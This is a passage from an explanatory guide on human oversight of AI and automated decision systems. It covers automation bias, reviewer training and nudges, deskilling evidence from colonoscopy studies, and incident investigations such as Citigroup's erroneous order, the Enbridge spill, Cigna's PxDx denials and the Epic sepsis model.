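Suspending the AI is safe only if staff can do its work and the work can wait while they do it. The insurer's system decides 400 claims a day, but its four handlers could decide only 120, even if deciding a claim takes no longer than reviewing one. The backlog would grow by 280 claims a day, and after just over four days a new claim would wait more than ten working days. The insurer therefore needs extra staff on call or simpler rules for routine claims.

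The OCC framework also highlights systems that stay online while taking inappropriate actions. An outage plan alone is not enough for these failures, because someone has to decide to switch to the fallback while the system appears to work normally.

| | Radiology list | Payment system | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff work unaided? | Usually, but more slowly | Only on a small share of payments | Yes, if they have practised with conventional tools |
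| How long can work wait? | Days for routine scans, minutes for a suspected brain haemorrhage | Hours for some transfers, seconds for card purchases | Seconds to minutes in an emergency |
| Possible fallback | Radiologists read the most urgent scans first | Fixed rules pass small payments and hold large ones | Operators use conventional control software |
| Main danger | An urgent scan waits unnoticed | Fraud gets through, or wages arrive late | Control changes hands during a disturbance |

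A radiology department can often suspend its AI safely. When the Mayo Clinic's artery-outlining algorithm failed, its specialists kept working but took more than twice as long. That delay might be acceptable for a routine scan but not for a stroke. If the AI also sorts scans by urgency, someone has to take over the sorting at once, or a patient with a haemorrhage may wait behind people with minor complaints.

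Payment systems handle too many transactions for people to screen by hand. If a bank suspends the AI that screens payments for fraud, it must either let payments through unchecked or block them all, and both do harm. As a compromise, the bank can set limits in advance that let small payments to known recipients through and leave large or unusual ones to its few reviewers. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that relying on a person to oversee every action by an AI agent is unlikely to be realistic. The Bank of England is considering automatic limits that could halt trading across a whole market.

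A power grid cannot pause while people catch up, because supply and demand must balance at every moment. If the AI only gives advice, operators can ignore it and keep using their usual tools. If it controls equipment directly, switching it off without a replacement could be more dangerous than leaving it on for a few minutes. The control room should keep conventional software running alongside the AI, define safe settings for the equipment to hold during a handover, and give the shift supervisor authority to start the handover. Operators who rarely work without the AI may lose the skill to take over, so drills should include the handover as well as the decision to stop the AI.

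## Correcting oversight that is too trusting or too suspicious

Escalation limits the harm from poor oversight, but it does not make reviewers better at catching errors. The remedy depends on why they get cases wrong. Reviewers who cannot detect errors need better information, more skill or more time. Reviewers who notice errors but do not object need different incentives, more authority or a lower threshold for objecting. Reviewers who object too often need to learn which of their overrides were wrong, and may need limits on when they can override.

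### Matching the remedy to the fault

A fall in d′ suggests that reviewers cannot see the errors, and a rise in c suggests that they are reluctant to object. To narrow down the cause, the deployer can show reviewers some of the seeded errors they missed again, mixed with correct outputs so that reviewers do not expect a fault in every case.

| What happens the second time | Likely fault | First remedy to try |
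|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find the error when they have longer | Too little time | Fewer cases per reviewer |
| They find it once they have another document or reading | Missing information | Add that source to the review screen |
| They still miss it, but an expert finds it | Too little skill | Training on that type of error |
| They say they noticed it the first time | Reluctance to object | Authority to object, and no penalty for doing so |

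The last row needs care, because people often believe afterwards that they had noticed something.

The wrong remedy can do more harm than good. Suppose the insurer's handlers catch only 40% of the errors in their queue, and a reminder to be more critical raises this to 60%, which is 260 more errors a year. If the handlers had only been reluctant to object, they would also wrongly override about 144 more correct decisions. If they had become worse at recognising errors, they would wrongly override about 456 more, because they would have to object to many more claims to find the same errors. If a missed error costs as much as a wrong override, the reminder helps in the first case and does harm in the second. The insurer could tell the two cases apart beforehand by checking the false override rate, which would be about 0.2% in the first and 1% in the second.

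### Two trials of training and prompts

Many deployers respond to automation bias by teaching staff about AI's weaknesses. Ihsan Qazi's team in Pakistan ran two randomised trials with physicians who had already received such training. The first, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

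Physicians offered error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases where both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the cases it affected. The averages also include physicians who didn't consult the AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants did.

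After 20 hours of training, the physicians in the trial were still vulnerable to bad advice. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, so the results do not show that the training was useless.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) reports the second trial, which tested a "nudge" shown alongside AI advice. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw the nudge, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for the case at hand. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval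 1.4 to 13.9), according to the trial's abstract.

According to the trial's registry entry at ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the signal. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

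This is good evidence that a prompt at the moment of decision can help people who have already had training. The nudge's general accuracy figure helps a physician judge how far to trust the system overall, while its signal for each case can help separate wrong recommendations from right ones. Because the treatment group saw both, the trial cannot show which part helped.

The benefit may also be smaller in daily use. Researchers had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 had a fair chance of spotting them. It might be just as confident as ChatGPT about a mistake that ChatGPT had made itself, and a green signal on a wrong answer could increase physicians' trust in it. The 7.6-point figure is an average across sound and flawed advice, so it does not show whether red and orange signals discouraged some physicians from following correct recommendations. Both trials measured a single session, so it is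 unclear whether the effect would last once physicians had seen hundreds of coloured signals.

### Answering first, and reading explanations

A deployer can also make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from a review of the research that such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps all failed. They did least for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

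*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the forcing steps that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome. Answering before seeing the AI's answer may also take longer, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues it did not improve accuracy compared with seeing the AI's answer first. Committing to an answer can also make people defend it against correct advice. A deployer that introduces this step should therefore measure both the catch rate and RAIR, the share of wrong first answers that reviewers correct when the AI is right.

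In five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, an AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A box around a suspicious patch on a scan meets this condition because the radiologist can look at the patch. A fluent argument for a diagnosis often does not, because checking it takes about as much work as making the diagnosis.

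Jabbour's team tested explanations with a deliberately biased AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sánchez writes that many explanation methods only approximate what the model did and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Explanations can therefore mislead reviewers, much as the citations did in Chanda's study.

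A deployer that wants to use explanations should ask for ones that point to evidence outside the AI. For example, an insurer's system could show the policy clause and invoice line behind each refusal, so that a claims handler can compare them in seconds.

### Learning from errors

Reviewers might learn which outputs to distrust by practising on a system's real mistakes. Such training has rarely been tested in medical education, according to *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which pilots a lecture on AI's limitations followed by a chatbot exercise. A recent experiment suggests that encountering errors and seeing their consequences is not enough.

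In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with a new drug. An AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered, but they still tended to trust the labels and struggled to learn that the labels were wrong. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice.

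The way people choose whom to treat helps explain this. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and to 15 of the others. About 18 of the "highly sensitive" patients will recover, compared with about 13 or 14 of the others, which seems to confirm the labels. The physician would have to compare only the treated patients to see that the recovery rates are the same in both groups.

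Feedback after each case can therefore strengthen a false belief. A deployer should give reviewers rates over many cases, broken down by what the AI recommended and what the reviewer did. For example, the insurer could tell a handler, "The system refused 40 of these claims because of a missing document. In 12 of them, the document was in the file." The experiment used an imaginary drug and gave physicians no other information about the patients, so physicians might learn faster when doing work they know well.

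### Accountability

If reviewers notice errors but keep quiet, more training will not help much. They may have good reasons for silence. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, argues that experts may feel safer agreeing with an AI, because if they overruled it and turned out to be wrong, they would have to defend that choice.

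Fear of liability may push clinicians either to accept or to reject AI recommendations. Sánchez explains that a clinician could be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites. The article advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a better reason than the fact that the system produced it.

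These are arguments about accountability, not measurements of its effect on catch rates, so a deployer should test any new rule on its own reviewers. If reviewers must write a reason only when they override, objecting takes more effort than agreeing, which will tend to raise c. A deployer with overtrusting reviewers could also ask for a short reason on a random sample of accepted cases, or drop the requirement for overrides. A deployer with suspicious reviewers could require reasons only for overrides. In both cases, managers should judge reviewers on whether they examined the evidence properly, because a careful decision can still turn out badly.

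### Reducing undue suspicion

Telling people that a system is accurate may not stop them from overriding it. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a system's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

Irritation can add to distrust. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that some doctors found one system's warning sound especially disturbing but did not mind the box it drew on the screen, although false markings could be exhausting. Removing a sound is cheaper than retraining a department, so a deployer should ask reviewers what annoys them before concluding that they distrust the system's output.

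Reviewers also need to know how their overrides turned out. Suppose the insurer's handlers still catch 60% of the errors in their queue but now override 5% of correct decisions instead of 1%. They then override 1,715 decisions a year, of which 935 (55%) were correct. Few handlers would guess this, since nobody tells them when an override was wrong. The insurer can measure this figure through blind re-review and share it with each handler. It should report missed errors at the same time, because handlers who hear only about their wrong overrides may stop overriding anything.

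If feedback fails, the insurer can limit overrides, for example by requiring a second handler to confirm each one, but this also blocks some justified overrides. Suppose the second handler confirms 80% of the justified overrides and 25% of the unjustified ones. Wrong overrides would fall by about 701 a year, but 156 more errors would get through. Leaving aside the second handler's time, the rule helps only if a missed error costs less than about 4.5 times as much as a wrong override. For this insurer a missed error costs five times as much, so the rule would do slightly more harm than good.

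The insurer could instead require confirmation only for types of claim where a missed error does little damage. It could also accept overrides only on the grounds suggested earlier for very accurate systems, such as a wrong input. No such limit should apply to stopping the system in an emergency, when waiting for a second opinion could be more dangerous.

### Do people lose skill?

Reviewers who rely on AI for months may become worse at the work itself. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done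 without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the new system.

The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

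A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the same months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who also commented for Science Media Centre, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

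The study's figures give further reasons for caution. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could be partly regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Either AI had made them less watchful even when they were using it, or something else had lowered detection at the centres. In a published reply to letters about the study, the researchers call their work "hypothesis-generating".

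The follow-up by Pedersen and colleagues is more reassuring. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

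AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting point, so there was no clear loss or gain of skill. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

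The Polish study measured doctors who were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the danger is greatest for reviewers who use AI most days and suddenly have to work without it, as in an outage.

Longer-term evidence is mixed. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years in doctors' adenoma detection without AI, although the doctors may have been improving with experience. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study did not randomise patients,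 so other differences between the groups could explain the gap in cancer detection.

### Scheduled work without AI

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals separately measure performance with and without AI, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. Neither colonoscopy study tested whether such periods preserve skill, or how many a doctor would need.

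Working without AI can also lead doctors to miss adenomas. Suppose a centre performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for 100 of them. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight of the 100 patients that they would have found with AI. The difference between days with and without AI at the Polish centres was only 2.9 points, or about three patients in 100, and the experienced Norwegians gained nothing measurable from AI.

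If the AI is unavailable for 2% of procedures, and practice prevents the whole six-point loss of skill, the centre gains about one patient a year with a detected adenoma, fewer than the three to eight it might lose. The balance could still favour practice if unaided skill also helps doctors find what the AI misses on ordinary days. Patients may also lose less than these figures suggest. AI leads doctors to remove 11% to 39% more harmless polyps, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

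Many deployers can have staff work unaided without losing the benefit of the AI. A radiologist can read a mammogram unaided and then see the AI's result before signing the report, so the patient benefits from both. A loan officer can do the same before the bank sends its decision. This takes a few minutes of staff time, and the deployer can also use the unaided answers for the testing it needs to do. Control-room operators can practise on a simulator, where mistakes don't cut off anyone's power. Live work without AI is harder to justify where the AI prevents serious harm and nobody can recheck the case afterwards.

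### Changing one thing at a time

A deployer that introduces training, a new screen and a lower caseload in the same month will not know which of them worked. It should test one change at a time, unless people are in danger:

1. Write down the suspected fault, the change and the result that would justify keeping it.
2. Measure the catch rate, the false override rate and review time again before starting. The figures that raised the alarm may have been low partly by chance, and would then improve without any remedy.
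3. Apply the change to a random half of cases or days, and keep the system version and caseload the same for both halves.
4. Retest both halves with the same kinds of seeded errors and correct outputs.
5. Keep the change if it reduces the total loss, including staff time. Otherwise drop it and try a remedy for the next most likely fault.
6. Repeat the test after several months, in case the effect has faded.

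The insurer could ask its handlers to record their own decision before they see the system's, on a random half of claims. It would need about 100 seeded errors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%. At two or three seeded errors a day, that would take around four months. To count wrong overrides, it could have someone blindly re-review every claim where the handlers overrode the system.

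Suppose handlers catch 40% of errors in the unchanged half of the queue and 60% in the changed half, while the false override rate rises from 1% to 2% and each review takes 14 minutes instead of 12. If the insurer extended the change to the whole queue, handlers would catch 260 more errors a year. Catching them would be worth 1,300 V if a missed error costs five times as much as a false override. The extra false overrides would cost 187 V and the extra time about 167 V, leaving a net gain of 946 V. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the change would lose 94 V and the insurer should drop it.

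The insurer should also check its staffing before it extends the change. At 14 minutes a claim, four handlers could review about 103 claims a day, but if one were away, three could review only 77, fewer than the 84 that arrive. Unless the insurer adds a fifth handler or reduces the number of claims to review, the change would soon leave handlers short of time, and the catch rate could fall again.

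## Finding out after an incident what failed

When an AI error gets past review and does harm, the deployer has to work out whether to fix the system, the oversight or both. The deployer should first save the input, the output, the confidence score and the system's version, before the vendor updates the system or staff clear the queue. It should also save a record of what the reviewer's screen showed, how many cases were waiting and how long the reviewer spent on this case.

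### Four questions

| Question | Where to look | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Was the output wrong by the system's specification? | Saved input and output; the vendor's description of the system's task | Examine what people did with a correct output |
| Did the review rule send the case to anyone? | Routing log and confidence score | Examine the rule, not the reviewers |
| Did the reviewer have the information, time and authority to stop the error? | The screen as it looked then, queue length, permissions | Change the working conditions |
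| Did the deployer know its catch rate? | Latest test, its date and its margin of error | Nobody can have accepted the risk knowingly |

The specification matters because an output can lead to harm without being wrong. An AI built to find bleeding in head scans is working as specified when it does not flag a tumour. If a hospital relied on it to find tumours, the hospital made the mistake.

The answers sort the incident into one of four findings.

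| Finding | The system | The oversight |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | Wrong more often, or in a different way, than the deployer had allowed for | Worked as well as tests had shown |
| Oversight failure | Right | People ignored or overrode it, or used it for the wrong task |
| Both | Wrong | Worse than the deployer believed, or missing |
| Risk knowingly accepted | Wrong, at a rate the deployer had measured | Worked as well as tests had shown, and a manager had approved the remaining risk |

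Suppose the insurer from the earlier sections wrongly refuses a family's claim. The system was 95% confident, above the 90% threshold, so no handler saw the claim. The insurer had calculated that about 700 errors a year would get through this way. If an authorized manager approved that figure, the insurer accepted the risk knowingly. It still owes the family the money, and it may decide the risk was too high.

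Now suppose the system was only 80% confident and a handler let the refusal through. Handlers miss about 520 of the 1,300 errors in their queue each year. If the insurer knew and approved that miss rate, the finding is again an accepted risk. But if the insurer still believed that handlers caught 90% of errors, it had accepted only 130 misses a year, and both the system and the oversight failed.

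### Why one missed error proves little

If a hospital's radiologists catch 75% of the AI's errors, the hospital should expect them to miss one in four. A miss that kills a patient is no better evidence of careless review than one that hurts nobody.

Repeated misses are stronger evidence. If misses are independent, the chance that radiologists miss three errors in a row is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. Suppose the hospital had thought there was a 10% chance that the catch rate had fallen to 40%. One miss should raise that estimate to 21%, and three in a row to 61%. That would justify a new round of seeded errors, but it would not prove that the catch rate had fallen.

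The 1.6% figure applies only to three errors the hospital picks in advance. Over 100 errors, the chance of at least one run of three misses is about 70%, so a hospital that searches its records for a bad streak will probably find one. Misses may also share a cause, for example if three scans are nearly identical. If the misses were highly dependent, in the sense used earlier for two reviewers, the chance of missing all three errors picked in advance would rise from 1.6% to about 10%.

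Incident files are a biased sample. They mostly contain errors that reviewers missed, because caught errors rarely lead to an investigation. To judge how reliably its reviewers catch errors, a hospital has to compare the misses with all the errors the AI made in the same period. If the AI makes 40 errors a year, radiologists who catch 75% of them will miss ten on average. They would miss 16 or more by chance in fewer than 3% of years.

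### Hindsight and the last person in the chain

Investigators know how the case ended, which makes the decisive clue look more obvious than it was at the time. To find out how visible the error was, the deployer can give the original file to ten comparable reviewers who don't know the outcome and have them make the decision. They see the file among ordinary cases, with the same screen and time limit as the original reviewer.

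If two or three of the ten reviewers miss the error, it was about as hard to spot as most. If seven miss it, the error was probably harder to spot, since ten reviewers with a 75% catch rate would do that badly on a typical error less than once in 200 tries. Retraining the original reviewer would then do little good, because most colleagues would have made the same mistake.

The reviewer is often the last person who could have stopped an error, so investigators looking for someone to blame tend to focus on the reviewer. They should examine every stage and ask what change would have prevented this error, and how many similar errors that change would prevent. For example, a better routing rule affects every radiologist's cases, so it could prevent more errors than retraining one radiologist.

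A reviewer can still be at fault. If the log shows that a radiologist had time to read a scan but signed the report without opening it, and most colleagues would have caught the error, the investigators should state that the radiologist was at fault. The hospital should then check whether other radiologists also sign reports without opening the scans.

### What carries over from ordinary automation

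Some of the best-documented incidents, at Citigroup, Knight Capital, Enbridge and Cigna, involved automation that follows fixed rules written by people, rather than AI. Their lessons about people still apply, because someone facing hundreds of warnings has the same limited attention whether a fixed rule or an AI model produced them.

The technical side of an investigation carries over less well to AI. When a fixed rule makes a mistake, engineers can often reproduce it and trace it to a particular setting or line of code. An AI model may give a different answer when given the same input again, and there may be no single faulty line. Investigators of an AI incident therefore depend more on records saved at the time.

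### Warnings that nobody read

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order for $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

The trader then checked a field that should have shown the order's value. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all the optional ones without reading the full list. Blocks that traders cannot override removed $248 billion of the order. A final box showed the remaining total of about $196 billion,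 and the trader clicked "OK".

An algorithm began selling the shares and generated alerts about 284 unusually large orders. The alerts appeared on the screens of a desk that normally monitored clients' trades and had taken over from an absent team eight minutes before the order. The desk did not escalate them. A second monitoring team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the danger had passed. The trader noticed the mistake first and cancelled the order after 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

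In this case a human made the original error and the software was the checker, but the same questions apply. Part of the system failed, because the value field was wrong, and the oversight failed too. The trader had a fair chance to catch the mistake, since the final box showed the right total, but the warnings were almost impossible to use. Citigroup had also neglected its limits. One of them suspends trading in a share after a sharp price move. Citigroup loosened it from 5% to 15% in March 2020 and did not review the new level until after the incident.

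An investigation that looked only at the trader would have missed the most useful remedy, an absolute limit on the total value of a basket of shares. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same kind of limit in London would have prevented the incident. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further £33.9 million.

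At Knight Capital, a US trading firm, warnings went to people who had no clear duty to read them. On 1 August 2012, some customer orders triggered a known coding defect in the firm's order router, which stopped registering when orders had been filled, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The router sent four million unintended orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 real ones, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). The firm lost more than $460 million.

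The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that an internal system at Knight Capital had sent 97 automated emails to a group of staff before the market opened. The emails mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

Here, too, both the system and the oversight failed. The oversight broke down at the second of the four questions, because the emails reached people but no rule made anyone responsible for acting on them. Blaming an employee for leaving one unopened would be hindsight. Ninety-seven emails now look like an unmistakable warning, but an investigator would need to know how many similar emails the group received on days when nothing was wrong.

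### Correct alarms that staff explained away

On 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), found that control-room staff did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours. They restarted the line twice, releasing 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons that spilled. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

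The leak-detection software had raised alarms within minutes of the rupture. An analyst attributed them to column separation, a gap in the oil that can produce similar readings, and suggested restarting the line with more pumping power. The operator, the shift lead and the on-call supervisor accepted this explanation without adding an independent judgment. None of the four had looked at the pipeline's elevation profile, which showed that a gap was unlikely to form near Marshall.

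This was mainly an oversight failure, because people repeatedly overrode a correct output. The software also had a smaller fault. During the first restart, its settings did not account for a closed valve, which generated extra signs of column separation and made its alarms less credible.

Enbridge staff had to shut the line down if they could not explain an alarm within ten minutes, a rule that should have limited the damage. The rule came from a 1991 rupture, when staff also blamed column separation and kept pumping for more than an hour, according to the NTSB account quoted in The Tyee (2012), a Canadian news site. One operator said that by 2010 staff were used to exceeding the ten minutes. During the restarts they followed an unapproved draft procedure that allowed this. An investigator who read only the written rules would conclude that Enbridge had a strong safeguard, so it helps to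 check the logs for how often staff follow such a rule.

Staff also treated the lack of calls as evidence that the line had not burst. A regional manager doubted there was a rupture because nobody had phoned to report oil, although the control room had not asked anyone near Marshall to look. Staff learned of the rupture when a gas company's technician called.

Public comments on the accident were harsher than the investigation. The Los Angeles Times article *NTSB report* (2012) quotes the board's chair comparing Enbridge's response to the Keystone Kops, the bungling policemen of silent films. But the NTSB's own report calls it "natural" for staff to assume column separation, because ruptures were rare and leak alarms were fairly common when lines started up or shut down. Most staff had experienced a leak only in annual simulator exercises.

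A natural assumption can still be a poor basis for action. If pumping oil into a burst pipe costs 1,000 times as much as a needless shutdown, operators should stop the line even when the chance of a rupture is about one in 1,000. The NTSB criticised Enbridge's procedures for not requiring staff to rule out a leak first. Correcting the procedures would protect every later shift, whereas a replacement analyst would have the same habits and instructions.

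### Approvals in 1.2 seconds

The dispute over the US health insurer Cigna is about whether humans reviewed its payment denials at all. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a Cigna system that compares each medical test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company considers it acceptable. When there was no match, company doctors denied the requests for payment in batches, without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

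At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 60,000 hours at the 12 minutes per claim that the insurer in the earlier examples allows. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

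The health plans of the patients in that lawsuit promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. A judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that this promise does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm at all.

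At this early stage, the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also dismissed parts of the case. Cigna produced evidence that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Investigators should confirm early that the system handled the case they are investigating. According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), witnesses were still giving testimony in August 2026, and arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would last until March 2027.

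If the allegations against Cigna are true, its doctors had neither the information nor the time to find a mistake, so the oversight failed even if the denials were right. Whether the system also failed is unknown, because neither the court nor ProPublica measured how many denials were wrong. One wrong denial was for a $350 vitamin D test, which another Cigna doctor also refused on appeal before an independent reviewer found it medically necessary.

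A later ProPublica article reports that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a different part of its business, appealed about one in five denied requests for advance approval, and that about 80% of the appealed denials were overturned. The 80% figure can't be used as an error rate for all denials either, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

### A sepsis model that fell short

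The Epic Sepsis Model itself performed poorly in deployment. Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records, released the first version in 2018 to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unlike the automation in the earlier cases, it was a statistical model trained on patient data.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found that it ranked patients correctly by risk 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% on the model's fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Guessing would score 50%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies of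 the model and reported 65%. An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that the review's research was largely on first-generation models.

Whether the model met its specification depends on the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. A deployer should agree with the vendor on what counts as a right answer before buying a system, because otherwise both could claim afterwards that they were correct.

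Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and learns from each hospital's own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems.

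| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients ranked correctly by risk | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second row uses a cut-off score at which the model flags 60% of sepsis cases before they meet the clinical definition. For version 2, that cut-off ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could get far too many alerts or far too few.

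Given these figures, investigators should be careful about blaming a nurse who dismissed an alert for a patient who then developed sepsis. Even with the better version, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis, so dismissing an alert would usually have been right. They should find out whether the nurse had any sign that this patient was different, and enough time to look.

At the same cut-off, 40% of patients who develop sepsis get no warning. If one of them dies, the investigation's finding depends on what the hospital knew. The hospital accepted the risk knowingly if it had tested the model on its own patients, chosen the cut-off using those results and kept other ways of spotting sepsis, but not if it had relied on the fact sheet. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the first results from Michigan. If version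 1 misses a case at one of these organisations, it can hardly argue that nobody could have known how weak the model was.

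## Independent audits and what regulators expect

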